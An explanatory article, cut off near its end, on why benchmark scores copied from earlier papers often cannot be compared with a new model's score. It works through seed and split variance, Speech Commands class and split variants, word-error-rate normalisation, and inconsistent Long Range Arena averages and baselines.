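# Comparing a new model with published benchmark scores when seeds and data splits were not matched

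## What goes into a published benchmark score

Machine-learning researchers compare models by means of benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset together with a rule for scoring a model's answers, and researchers treat the resulting number as a sign of progress on some wider task, such as recognising spoken keywords. A paper that introduces a model usually prints its score in a table beside the scores of older models. Often the authors did not produce the older figures themselves but took them from earlier papers. Here is such a table, with invented numbers, for a test set of 2,000 recordings:

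| Model | Error on the test set | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 4.1% | The authors' own training and scoring |
| Older model | 4.4% | The older model's paper |

The new model got 82 recordings wrong and the older one 88. The gap of 0.3 percentage points may mean that the new design is better, but the new model may also have had a lucky training run, or its team may have trained several copies and reported the best one. Perhaps the two teams divided the data differently and the older model faced harder recordings. Perhaps the older team spent less effort on tuning, or its scoring script marked as wrong some answers that the newer script accepts. A reader cannot tell from the table which of these explanations are correct.

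### Ranking papers by single scores

Benchmarks became popular in machine learning in the 1980s through a dataset repository at UCI and competitions sponsored by the American agencies DARPA and NIST, according to *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation. Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first ones to the late 1950s. Once everyone has the same dataset, a team can train its model and add its score to the published ones without running the older models again. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 reports on open-weight language models, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

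When seeds and data splits are not matched, a new model's score may differ from a published one by chance. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a training method with itself, changing only the random numbers, and a standard significance test often showed a significant difference between the two copies. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that chance variation in the benchmarks they studied was about as large as the typical improvement from one published result to the next. Improvements can become very small on old benchmarks, where Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, describe researchers competing for the last 0.01%.

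Hardt reports that absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of well-known image models does, even to a dataset that researchers built to be as unlike the original as possible. However, the researchers trained all the architectures from scratch themselves. The result is therefore good evidence for rankings produced in one set-up, but weak evidence for ranking two models whose scores come from different laboratories and differ by 0.3 points.

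### Splits, runs, seeds and baselines

Developers divide a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, on which they compare versions of the model, and a test set, which they should keep for the final score. This division is called a split. Hyperparameters are settings that the developers choose and the model does not learn, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step. Tuning means trying different hyperparameter values and keeping those that do best on the validation set. A run consists of training the model once, from start to finish, and then scoring it once on the test set.

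Reimers and Gurevych distinguish between a model, which is one particular set of trained weights, and a learning approach, which is the whole method that produced it, including the architecture, optimisation algorithm and loss function. The same approach gives a different model on every run. Results tables tend to obscure this distinction because they label each row with the name of the approach, even though the score may come from a single model.

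A paper's baselines are the models it compares its own model with. A baseline is copied if the paper reuses a published score, and re-run if the authors trained or scored the competing model in their own set-up. The report on the language model *Rufus-Air* (2026) labels its copied baselines unusually clearly. It prints them in grey columns, states that these "are not our measurements", and lists the source of every cell.

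A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) explains that the seed typically fixes the initial weights, and may also fix which training items the model sees together and which units the program switches off at random during training (dropout). If the developers use augmentation (random changes to the training items, such as added noise), the seed may control that too. In some programs it also determines the data split. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) kept its splits fixed, so its seeds controlled only the initial weights and the order of the data. "Five seeds" can therefore mean five training runs on one split or on five different splits, and a reader has to find out which before using the spread of the scores.

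Publishing the seed is not enough to make a run repeatable. PyTorch's documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), warns that identical seeds may give different results on another PyTorch release, platform or type of processor.

### A score as a sum

All of this fits into one line of bookkeeping:

published score = expected score of the recipe + seed effect + split effect + item sampling error + protocol difference + selection effect

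A recipe's expected score is the average it would reach over endless repetitions, each with fresh seeds and fresh data, all measured the same way. The goal of comparing two recipes is to compare their expected scores, which nobody observes directly. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore treat a benchmark figure as one draw of a random variable. They also count the tuning procedure as part of the recipe, so careless tuning worsens a good design's expected score, and a gap between two expected scores reflects the designs alone only if both had the same chance to be tuned.

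The seed effect is how far one run's random numbers moved the score from that average. The split effect comes from which items happened to land in the training and validation parts. Item sampling error arises because the test part is a finite sample of the items it might have held. For classification, its size is easy to estimate. If a model errs on each item independently with probability τ, its error rate on *n* items has a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/*n*). For an error rate of 4.4% on 2,000 recordings, this is 0.46 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap in the invented table. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula agreed well with the spread they measured on three classification tasks when they redrew the data.

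Protocol differences, meaning anything the two teams did differently in measuring, can be large. Liao and colleagues report that unstated options in BLEU, a machine-translation score, can move a result by as much as 1.8 points, whereas 0.14 points separated the top two systems on one leaderboard. In Tau2-Bench, a test in which a language model plays the part of a user, the choice of that model alone shifts a score by up to 23.7 points, according to the *Rufus-Air* report.

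The selection effect arises when authors report the best of several runs. Luck in a single arbitrary run averages out to zero over many papers, but reporting the best of ten biases scores upward. This bias remains even when the run is chosen by its validation score, which is the proper procedure. Reimers and Gurevych compared copies of the same recipe, choosing each copy's best of 50 runs by validation score. Spurious differences remained common because a high validation score only weakly predicted a high test score.

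The terms can produce a gap between two equally good recipes. Suppose that both recipes in the table have an expected error of 4.3%. The new team reported the best of several runs, which lowered its figure by 0.2 points. The older team's script counted some borderline answers as wrong, which raised its figure by 0.1 points. The table then shows 4.1% for the new recipe and 4.4% for the older one.

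The largest source of chance variation in a score depends on what the researchers repeat. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, reran a trained model that always picks its most probable next word. The seed could therefore change little, and item sampling was the main source of uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the training itself, and the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error.

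One can always write a score as a sum of these terms, but their variances add up only if the terms are independent, and Bouthillier and colleagues warn that they are not. A seed that does well on one split may do badly on another. Redrawing a split also usually changes the test items along with the training items, so measured split variance includes item sampling error.

Bethard objects to averaging over seeds. Bethard argues that the seed is one more hyperparameter, which developers should tune like the others, and that runs differing only in their seed show a "small biased slice" of what an architecture can do. Of 85 language-processing papers that Bethard checked, 48 either fixed a single seed or compared models by varying the seed alone. The objection is strong when the goal is to find the best finished model. To compare recipes, Bethard would vary all the hyperparameters and Bouthillier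 and colleagues would repeat the tuning, and the two approaches are nearly equivalent.

### What cancels

Subtracting one row from the other removes whatever the two scores have in common. In a matched comparison both models use the same splits, scoring, training set-up and tuning budget, and the researchers pair the results run by run. A copied score leaves much more behind, even when it comes from the same standard test set:

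| Term | Matched comparison | Copied score, same test set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | The difference between the designs, at equal tuning | Design and tuning effort mixed together |
| Seed effect | Remains, but shrinks as runs are added | Remains, often from a single run |
| Split effect | The shared part cancels | Remains if training or validation parts differ |
| Item sampling error | The shared difficulty cancels | The shared difficulty cancels, but the size of the rest is unknown |
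| Protocol difference | Cancels | Remains wherever preparation or scoring differs |
| Selection effect | Cancels roughly, if both sides follow one rule | Remains, at an unknown size |

If the test split contains many noisy recordings, both models lose points and the difference between their scores hardly changes. That difference comes only from recordings that one model gets wrong and the other gets right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that, for language models, comparing answers item by item can detect differences several times smaller than comparing overall scores can. But this requires the older model's individual answers, which a published percentage does not include.

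Giving both models the same seed does little to cancel seed effects, because the same random numbers then initialize two differently shaped networks. Averaging each model's score over several runs reduces these effects.

### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose five training runs of the new model on one split had given accuracies of 95.3, 95.7, 96.0, 96.2 and 96.3%. The mean is 95.9%, or 4.1% error. The standard deviation describes how far single runs lie from the mean. The deviations are −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.66. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 0.165, and the square root of that, 0.41 points, is the standard deviation. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.41/√5 = 0.18 points. With twenty runs, the standard deviation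 would stay at about 0.4, while the standard error would fall to 0.09.

"95.9 ± 0.4" and "95.9 ± 0.2" can describe the same five runs, the first with the standard deviation and the second with the standard error, so a table is ambiguous unless it says which one it reports. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, remarks that many medical authors choose the standard error because it makes their data look less variable. When a copied score comes from a single run, the standard deviation is the relevant measure, but it can't be estimated from that one score. The older model's 4.4% error is an accuracy of 95.6%, and one of the new model's five runs did worse, with an error of 4.7%. If that had been the only run, the table would have shown the new model losing. Printing every individual score is best, because two summary numbers don't show whether the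 distribution is lopsided, and Coakley and Gundersen often found lopsided distributions in time-series forecasting.

Dividing by the square root also assumes that the runs are independent. Five runs on one split with one set of tuned hyperparameters share whatever luck the split and the tuning brought. For *k* runs with standard deviation σ and an average correlation ρ between them, Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean as

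σ²/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) ρσ²

If the scores of different runs have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 0.66σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. The standard error would be 0.45σ if the runs were independent, but with this correlation it stays above 0.55σ however many runs are added. In one set of experiments, up to 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were at best about as informative as two runs that varied every source of randomness, including hyperparameter tuning.

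### Three levels of matching

How much cancels depends on how much the two teams had in common. This overlap can be divided into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

1. Same test set and scoring. Both models answer the same items, and the same rules turn the answers into a score. This takes care of scoring differences and of the shared difficulty of the items.
2. Same list of splits. Both models also train and validate on the same items. If there are several splits, each one yields a score for either model, and the researcher can subtract the two before averaging.
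3. Same training set-up and tuning budget. Both models get the same data preparation, augmentation and outside training data, and their developers try equally many hyperparameter settings and choose among runs by the same rule.

A shared standard test set gives only the first level, and only if the scoring agrees. Suppose two teams both follow an official list of 2,000 test recordings. One team trains only on the official training part. The other tunes on the validation part and then trains once more on the training and validation parts together, which Bouthillier and colleagues note is customary. The second team's model has learned from more data, but the results table shows only two percentages for the same test.

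## Checking that two scores come from the same test

Two papers can report scores on the same dataset but from different tests. Before estimating noise, a reader should find out which version of the dataset each score comes from, which classes the model had to choose among, which split, form of input, metric and scoring code were used, and whether the model could use the whole input before answering. Papers usually give these details in the experimental set-up or an appendix, not in the results table.

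### Versions and classes in Speech Commands

Speech Commands is a public collection of one-second recordings of single English words. Pete Warden of Google made it for keyword spotting, in which a small model on a phone or other device listens for a few words such as "stop" or "go". Version 1, released in August 2017, has 64,727 recordings of 30 words from 1,881 speakers, and version 2 has 105,829 recordings of 35 words from 2,618 speakers (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*).

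Warden trained the same small network on each version and scored both copies on both test sets:

| | Trained on version 1 | Trained on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on version 1 | 85.4% | 89.7% |
| Tested on version 2 | 82.7% | 88.2% |

The larger training set raises accuracy by 4.3 or 5.5 points, and the newer test set lowers it by 1.5 or 2.7. If a team trained and tested this network on version 2 and reported the result beside a copied version 1 score, the table would show a 2.8-point gain even though the design had not changed.

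The classes also vary. Warden's original task has twelve: ten command words ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop", "go"), an "unknown" class for other words, and a "silence" class for clips without speech. Each class makes up a twelfth of the test. Warden published a standard set of test files for each version. The 35-class task treats every word in version 2 as its own class and has no "unknown" or "silence" class. *The Heidelberg spiking datasets for the systematic evaluation of spiking neural networks* (Cramer, Stradmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the 35-class task and describes it as harder than the 12-class one.

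Other papers use different variants of the test. *Text Anchor Based Metric Learning for Small-footprint Keyword Spotting* (2021) uses 12 classes on version 1 but 16 on version 2. *End-to-end Keyword Spotting using Xception-1d* (2021) defines four tasks on the same recordings, one of which separates only "left", "right" and everything else. Its ten-command task labels all the remaining words "unknown". The ten commands make up 36% of the recordings in version 2, so a program that always answered "unknown" would be right about 64% of the time under this rule, compared with 8.3% on Warden's balanced test.

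The same problem arose with state-space models, which are sequence models built on a linear recurrence. In *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced S4D, a simpler version of S4, the best-known early state-space model. They tested S4D on all 35 classes and warn in a footnote that S4 and a line of earlier work used a 10-class subset, so the older results are not directly comparable with theirs. They knew of no strong baselines for the full task on raw audio, so they trained four convolutional networks themselves. The subset is still used in *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference* (2026), which reports 97.40% on ten keywords, a score that can't be ranked against any 35-class score.

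### Splits and silence clips

Speech Commands comes with an official split, given in two text files that list the validation and test recordings. A hash function turns each file name into a fixed number, which determines the part of the split the recording belongs to. Recordings therefore stay in the same part from one version to the next, so the version 1 training set contains none of the version 2 test recordings.

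A paper that reports using a "standard split" may not have used these lists. *Text Anchor Based Metric Learning* took its version 2 test words from the official list and added silence clips, for a total of 11,413 test items. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) also describes a "standard split" of version 2, but with 20,382 test recordings. At least 8,900 of those must come from the official training or validation parts. Running a published model on the larger test set would not make the scores comparable, because the model may have trained on some of the recordings. In fields where many papers draw their own splits, such as speech emotion recognition, a reader has to ask for the list of files.

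Scores are also noisier on smaller test sets. The 12-class test on version 1 in *Deep Residual Learning for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2017) had about 2,700 clips. By the formula for item sampling error, a 4% error rate has a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points on 2,700 clips and 0.14 on 20,382.

Clips in the "silence" class are random one-second cuts from a handful of longer noise recordings. Quintas, Ferrané and Pellegrini (2024), in *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands*, warn that the same stretch of noise is likely to appear in both the training data and the validation or test data, which makes the class too easy. They believe that researchers often ignore this, and they left the class out. Their larger network averaged 98.49% over five seeds. They list this beside a copied score of 98.6% for another network, and note that the two are not directly comparable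 because the test for the copied score included silence.

The note matters to the comparison. If silence clips had made up a twelfth of their test and the network had classified them all correctly, with its accuracy on the words unchanged, its score would have been (11 × 98.49 + 100)/12 = 98.62%, slightly above the copied figure instead of slightly below it.

### What the model receives, and when

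A model can receive a Speech Commands clip as 16,000 raw sound-wave values or as a much shorter table of sound energies at different pitches. The 2026 paper on elastic state-space models used a table of 100 time steps. Gu and colleagues used the raw values and noted that earlier work typically used prepared features. The two inputs must match if the claim is about the network design alone, but they may differ if the claim is that one complete system recognises words better than another, because the preparation is then part of the system. Cramer and colleagues wanted to compare the designs of spiking neural networks, which pass signals as brief pulses. Results would be hard to compare if each group converted sound into pulses in its own way, so they published the converted recordings.

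The sampling rate matters too. Gu and colleagues trained models on audio with 16,000 values per second and tested them on clips with every other value removed. An S4 model's score fell from 96.08% to 91.32%, and a convolutional network's fell from 95.51% to 7.26%.

Another difference is easy to miss because it need not change the files at all. A causal model, which Gu and colleagues call autoregressive, uses only the past at each moment, as a device must if it responds while someone is still speaking. A bidirectional model reads the clip forwards and backwards. Gu and colleagues tested five variants both ways, on the same 35-class task:

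| Model | Past only | Both directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4-LegS | 93.60% | 96.08% | 2.48 |
| S4-FouT | 91.78% | 95.27% | 3.49 |
| S4D-LegS | 93.57% | 95.83% | 2.26 |
| S4D-Inv | 93.40% | 96.18% | 2.78 |
| S4D-Lin | 93.37% | 96.25% | 2.88 |

S4-LegS gains 2.48 points from reading both ways. Excluding S4-FouT, which trails in both columns, the causal models, which read only the past, are within 0.23 points of each other, and the bidirectional models are within 0.42. The weakest bidirectional model beats the strongest causal one. Copying a score from the wrong column would therefore produce a gap several times larger than most of the real differences between the models.

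A reader can't correct for this by adding a constant, because the gain ranges from 2.26 to 3.49 points. The ranking also changes. S4-LegS is first among the causal models but third among the bidirectional ones, and S4D-Lin moves from fourth to first.

Later papers have copied from both columns. *W4S4* (2025) correctly compares its causal model with the causal scores of 93.60% and 91.78%. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) reprints the bidirectional scores in a table that gives the number of classes and the sampling rates but not the reading direction. Anyone reusing a row from that table has to look up the direction in Gu and colleagues.

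The metric needs checking too. Gu and colleagues also report 90.68% for a smaller causal S4-LegS, but this is its best validation accuracy, while the 93.60% is a test score. Warden's baseline scored 88.2% on separate clips but correctly recognised only 46% of the words in a ten-minute stream of audio, where it was not told when each word began.

Reading direction matters just as much when a model transcribes whole sentences. *Oído* (2026), a speech recogniser for a five-dollar chip, has word error rates of 3.43% and 7.78% on its two test sets when it processes each full recording before transcribing it. When the same model transcribes as the sound arrives, the rates are 4.86% and 11.03%, about 42% more errors on each set.

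### Word error rate and text normalisation

The word error rate (WER) compares a system's transcript with a human reference transcript. A program finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other and divides it by the length of the reference:

WER = (substituted words + missing words + inserted words) / words in the reference

The result depends on what counts as the same word. Suppose the reference is "Yes, it's true: she sold forty-two books there last week." and a system returns "yes it is true she sold 42 books there last week". The system has understood everything. Its WER still depends on how the scoring program rewrites the two texts before comparing them, a step called normalisation:

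| Normalisation of both texts | Edits | Words in the reference | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Lower case, no punctuation except apostrophes, hyphens become spaces | 4 | 11 | 36% |
| The same, and "it's" becomes "it is" | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| The same, and numbers become digits | 0 | 11 | 0% |

In the second row, "it is" counts as one wrong word and one inserted word, and "42" counts as one wrong word and one missing word. Normalisation also changes the denominator. If the system had transcribed "books" as "cooks", that one error would add 9.1 percentage points to the error rate with numbers written as digits and 8.3 with numbers written as words.

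The effects are smaller on real datasets, because most sentences contain no numbers, but still large enough to change rankings. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) scored several recognisers with and without converting numbers to digits. They estimate that the mismatch between digits and written-out numbers changes WER by up to 1 point on VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, and by up to 2 points on Polish parliamentary speech.

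In one comparison, Kacprzak and Fraś tested OpenAI's Whisper with and without a prompt that makes it write numbers as words. Against an English reference with written-out numbers, Whisper had a lower error rate with the prompt (8.38%) than without it (8.46%). After they converted the numbers in both the reference and the transcripts, it had a lower error rate without the prompt (7.87%) than with it (8.36%).

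Many teams reuse Whisper's normalisation code. For English, it expands contractions, turns number words into digits and unifies British and American spelling, but for other languages it does little more than remove capitals and punctuation. It also makes mistakes. Kacprzak and Fraś gave it "One hundred, two, one, one." as the reference and "100, 2, 1, 1." as the output. The code merged the reference into the number 10211 but turned the output into four words, "100 2 one one", which gave a word error rate of 400%.

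The choice of scoring program affects word error rate (WER) much less than the choice of normalisation does. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) scored 691,648 transcripts in 52 languages. Two programs gave WERs of 29.9% and 30.1% when both ignored capitals and punctuation. Three complete sets of normalisation rules gave average WERs across languages of 35.7%, 39.6% and 43.4% for the same transcripts.

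The leading systems are much closer together than that. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies one set of rules to 86 systems, and the top ten on English score between 5.42% and 6.05%. QCRI's *ASR Leaderboard* for Arabic and English uses rules that preserve digits and contractions, so scores from the two leaderboards aren't directly comparable. Scoring programs also differ in how they treat fillers such as "um" and recordings for which a system returns nothing. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of speech that mixes languages, counts an empty transcript as missing every word. A program that skipped such recordings would improve the system's score by leaving out those errors.

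Differences in normalisation are easy to correct if the transcripts are public. The *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard* publishes each system's raw output beside the reference, so anyone can rescore it under different rules without running a model.

### A checklist for comparability

The table below groups the mismatches by what a reader can still do with the two scores. If a paper doesn't state one of the listed details, its code may show it. If the code doesn't show it either, it is safest to assume a mismatch.

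| Mismatch | Consequence | Reason or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different classes, such as 10, 12 or 35 words | Forbids comparison | The tasks differ in difficulty, and no formula converts one score into the other |
| Different test recordings, through another version or split | Forbids comparison | Rescoring a public model helps only if it never trained on the new test items |
| Past only against whole input | Forbids comparison of designs | The gain from seeing the whole input differs from model to model |
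| Raw audio against prepared features | Forbids comparison of designs | Two complete systems may still compete |
| Different metrics, or validation against test scores | Forbids comparison | Look for a matching figure elsewhere in the paper |
| Different text normalisation | Correctable with transcripts | Rescore both systems under one set of rules |
| A "silence" class in only one test | Correctable with results for each class | Leave the class out and recompute |
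| Different averaging rules, as for failed tasks in the Long Range Arena | Correctable with results for each task | Recompute both averages by one rule |
| Different scoring programs, same normalisation | Adds uncertainty | About 0.2 points in Kuhn and Zimmermann's test |
| "Unknown" words drawn afresh under the same rule | Adds uncertainty | Treat as item sampling error |
| A score rounded to one decimal place | Adds uncertainty | Up to 0.05 points either way |

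## Checking how strong the published baseline was

Two scores from the same test can still be hard to compare if one team put more effort into training its model than the other. The Long Range Arena shows how much this can matter. It is a set of six classification tasks with long inputs, which Tay, Dehghani and colleagues introduced in *Long Range Arena* (2020). They trained eleven models on it, including the standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, which compares every item of the input with every other item. The other ten were cheaper variants. The Transformer scored as follows:

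| Task | What the model has to do | Chance | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Work out the result of nested operations such as maximum and median | 10% | 36.37% |
| Text | Judge whether a film review is positive, reading it character by character | 50% | 64.27% |
| Retrieval | Judge whether a citation links two papers | 50% | 57.46% |
| Image | Classify a small grey picture whose pixels arrive in a single row | 10% | 42.44% |
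| Pathfinder | Judge whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture of 1,024 pixels | 50% | 71.40% |
| Path-X | The same with 16,384 pixels | 50% | Failed |

Later papers have copied the last column many times, as the baseline that a new model has to beat.

### Three averages from the same scores

All eleven models failed on Path-X, so Tay and colleagues left it out and gave the Transformer an average of 54.39% over five tasks. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, the first model to solve Path-X. They averaged over all six tasks and counted a failure as 50%, which gives the Transformer 53.66%. Other papers count a failure as zero, which gives 45.32%. The choice affects S4's lead:

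| Treatment of Path-X | Transformer | S4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 54.39% | 84.03% | 29.6 |
| Failure counts as 50% | 53.66% | 86.09% | 32.4 |
| Failure counts as 0% | 45.32% | 86.09% | 40.8 |

*HGRN2* (2024), which introduces a recurrent network, lists a Transformer with an average score of 47.81%. This is the sum of five scores divided by six, which counts the task the Transformer failed as zero. That task has yes-or-no answers, so a failed model would score roughly 50% by guessing. Counting the failure as 50% would raise the average to 56.14%.

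As long as every model fails on Path-X and on nothing else, the rule for counting failures doesn't change their order. But averages aren't comparable when one table mixes rules. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) found this problem in the paper on DSS, a simplified S4, while surveying state-space models in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*. The DSS paper counts its own models' failures as zero but copies the Transformer's average of 53.66%, which counts a failure as 50%.

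*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022), which introduced the state-space model S5, contains another case. Its table gives averages of 61.41% for H-Trans1D and 59.37% for Luna-256, two efficient Transformers that both fail on Path-X. The first average covers only the other five tasks, while the second includes Path-X as 50%. Counting the failure as 50% for H-Trans1D too would lower its average to 59.51% and shrink its lead from 2.04 points to 0.14.

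The rule can also reverse a ranking. In the same table, a convolutional network called CCNN fails on two tasks but averages 68.02%, above the 66.59% that later papers list for Mamba, a newer state-space model. If the failures counted as zeros, CCNN would average 51.35%, far below Mamba.

Recalculating every average from the task scores is worthwhile, partly because it catches simple errors. The five task scores of the Sinkhorn Transformer, a 2020 model, average 51.48%, but Tay and colleagues give 51.39%, and *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025), which copies the same five scores, gives 51.29%.

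### Two versions of the S4 baseline

S4's row has also changed. Gu, Goel and Ré first reported an average of 80.48%, then replaced it with 86.09% from follow-up papers. They describe the newer figures as results for the same model with "only minor hyperparameter changes". The text of their paper still gives 80.48%, but the table above it gives 86.09%, and in the caption they ask readers to consult an appendix before citing the table.

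The difference of 5.6 points changes how large a rival's gain looks. S5 averages 87.46%, and Smith and colleagues compare it with the updated row. Here is what the comparison would have looked like with either row:

| Task | S4, first version | S4, updated | S5 | S5's lead over the first version | S5's lead over the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 58.35% | 59.60% | 62.15% | 3.80 | 2.55 |
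| Text | 76.02% | 86.82% | 89.31% | 13.29 | 2.49 |
| Retrieval | 87.09% | 90.90% | 91.40% | 4.31 | 0.50 |
| Image | 87.26% | 88.65% | 88.00% | 0.74 | −0.65 |
| Pathfinder | 86.05% | 94.20% | 95.33% | 9.28 | 1.13 |
| Path-X | 88.10% | 96.35% | 98.58% | 10.48 | 2.23 |
| Average | 80.48% | 86.09% | 87.46% | 6.98 | 1.37 |

A paper that copied the older row instead of the newer one would report a gain five times as large and a win on Image rather than a loss.

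Whether simpler relatives of S4 score higher than S4 depends on which S4 row is used. DSS, with an average of 81.88%, is 1.4 points above the first version and 4.2 below the update. S4D, at 84.89% with its standard initial values, is 4.4 points above the first version and 1.2 below the update. The DSS comparison is further complicated by direction, because Somvanshi and colleagues report that the DSS models process sequences only forwards, while S4D and S5 process them in both directions.

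S4 gained those 5.6 points without a new design. The gain is about four times S5's lead over the updated row, so a little extra tuning on one side could plausibly produce a lead as large as S5's. Smith and colleagues did follow the S4 procedure, average over three seeds and keep the parameter counts comparable. Somvanshi and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences between the leading models on this benchmark are about as large as the variation from protocol choices.

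Some rows don't come from the model's own developers. Somvanshi and colleagues point out that neither the Mamba paper nor its successor reports any Long Range Arena results. *HGRN2* attributes its Mamba row to Alonso and colleagues, and the same six scores appear in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025). The 66.59% average therefore measures how well one outside team trained Mamba on these tasks. Anyone using it as a baseline should check how many settings that team tried.

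### How weak the 2020 Transformer was

Tay and colleagues did not tune the 2020 models individually. There were too many settings to search, so they fixed the number of layers and similar hyperparameters for all the models. They warned that thorough tuning could change both the best scores and the models' ranking, and did not want readers to treat their table as conclusive about which model is best.

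The Retrieval score is the clearest sign that the Transformer could do better. The original 57.46% is not far above chance, but *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (2023) found that other papers reported 79.14%, 79.35% and 82.3% for standard Transformers on the same task. Replacing only the original Retrieval score with 79.14% would raise the five-task average from 54.39% to 58.72%.

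Teams that retrained a standard Transformer have usually beaten the 2020 average. *FLARE* (2025) reports an average of 57.47% over five tasks for its standard Transformer. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) lists two published Transformer averages, 54.39% and 57.37%, and reports 60.41% for its own. That Transformer kept the hyperparameters of earlier work but used a newer position encoding. It scored 45.05% on ListOps, compared with 36.37% in the original table, but did slightly worse than the original on both image-based tasks.

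Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, improved the baseline much further. They trained a Transformer from random initial weights, as the benchmark intends, and reached 74.28% over six tasks, 20.6 points above the copied baseline. They used rotary position encoding, which rotates each item's vector by an angle that depends on the item's position, so that the network can tell how far apart two items are. They also trained until the validation score stopped improving and used a larger network for some tasks.

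Size alone can't explain the improvement. On ListOps and Text, the network kept its width and number of layers and still gained 11.5 and 14.8 points. On Image, the score rose from 42.44% to 75.04%, but a rotary Transformer with about 100,000 parameters, roughly as many as the 2020 network had for this task, scored 68.51%. Most of the improvement on Image must therefore come from the position encoding and the training.

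The Path-X result is less secure. The new Transformer scored 84.72% when trained from scratch, but an appendix to the same paper reports that a Transformer trained from scratch was still at or below 52% on its own training data after eight epochs (passes through the data). Success seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Even if Path-X counted as a failure, the new Transformer would average 68.5%, about 15 points above the baseline that papers usually copy.

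A gain over weak baselines can shrink or disappear against stronger ones. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* reports that its model, Converter, averages 75.94% on five tasks, 14 points above the next-best model in its table. The rotary Transformer averages 72.19% on those tasks, which cuts the margin to 3.7 points, and the updated S4 averages 84.03%, 8.1 points above Converter. Leaving S4 out may be reasonable if the aim is only to rank Transformer variants, but then the margin shouldn't be read as progress on long sequences in general.

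### Self-pretraining

Amos and colleagues also added self-pretraining, in which the Transformer first trains on the inputs of the task's own training set without their labels. It learns to fill in a hidden part of each input: half of the pixels in the image-based tasks, 15% of the characters in Text and Retrieval, and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. In a causal version, it instead predicts each item from the ones before it. Starting from the learned weights, the network then trains as usual on the same training set with labels.

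Amos and colleagues first pretrained Transformers of the 2020 sizes on the task inputs. The average score rose from 53.66% to 81.34% when the models were trained to fill in hidden items, and to 81.81% when they were trained to predict the next item. Amos and colleagues attribute the gain to what the models learned from the inputs. However, they copied the 53.66% from published results, while for their own runs they searched for good learning rates and batch sizes and changed how the network combines its outputs into one answer. Some of the 28-point gain may come from these changes.

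Their second experiment is a better test because they trained the Transformer both ways themselves, with rotary encoding and the larger sizes:

| | From scratch | Self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.28% | 86.21% |
| S4 | 86.09% (copied) | 86.75% |
| S4's lead | 11.8 | 0.5 |

The paper emphasises that the self-pretrained Transformer, at 86.21%, surpasses S4's 86.09%, but a lead of 0.12 points is too small to mean anything. When the team retrained S4 for another experiment, it scored 87.83% on Image and 87.51% on Text, compared with 88.65% and 86.82% in the copied row. Both differences are several times larger than the Transformer's lead. The second column is a fairer comparison because both models were self-pretrained, and it shows a near tie on average. The Transformer did better on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, while S4 did better on the three image-based tasks, including by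 4.0 points on Path-X.

The near tie doesn't extend to every dataset. On the 35-word Speech Commands task, S4's lead over the Transformer fell from 9.2 points to 5.0 for models that read the clip in both directions, but just from 9.1 to 9.0 for models that read it only forwards.

Pretraining on outside text also helped, though the published averages understate the gain. Amos and colleagues tested Pythia, a language model with 70 million parameters, once with random initial weights and once after its usual training on a large body of text. They report averages of 62.76% and 68.04%, but the first leaves out Path-X and the second counts it as 50%. Counting Path-X as 50% in both lowers the first average to 60.63%, so the gain from pretraining is 7.4 points, not 5.3.

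### Two objections to the new baseline

One objection is that self-pretraining changes what the benchmark tests. Tay and colleagues deliberately excluded pretraining because they thought many papers had confused the merits of an architecture with the benefits of pretraining, and because they wanted groups without large computing budgets to be able to take part. If the goal is to compare how well designs learn long-range connections from labelled examples alone, S4's lead of 11.8 points still stands.

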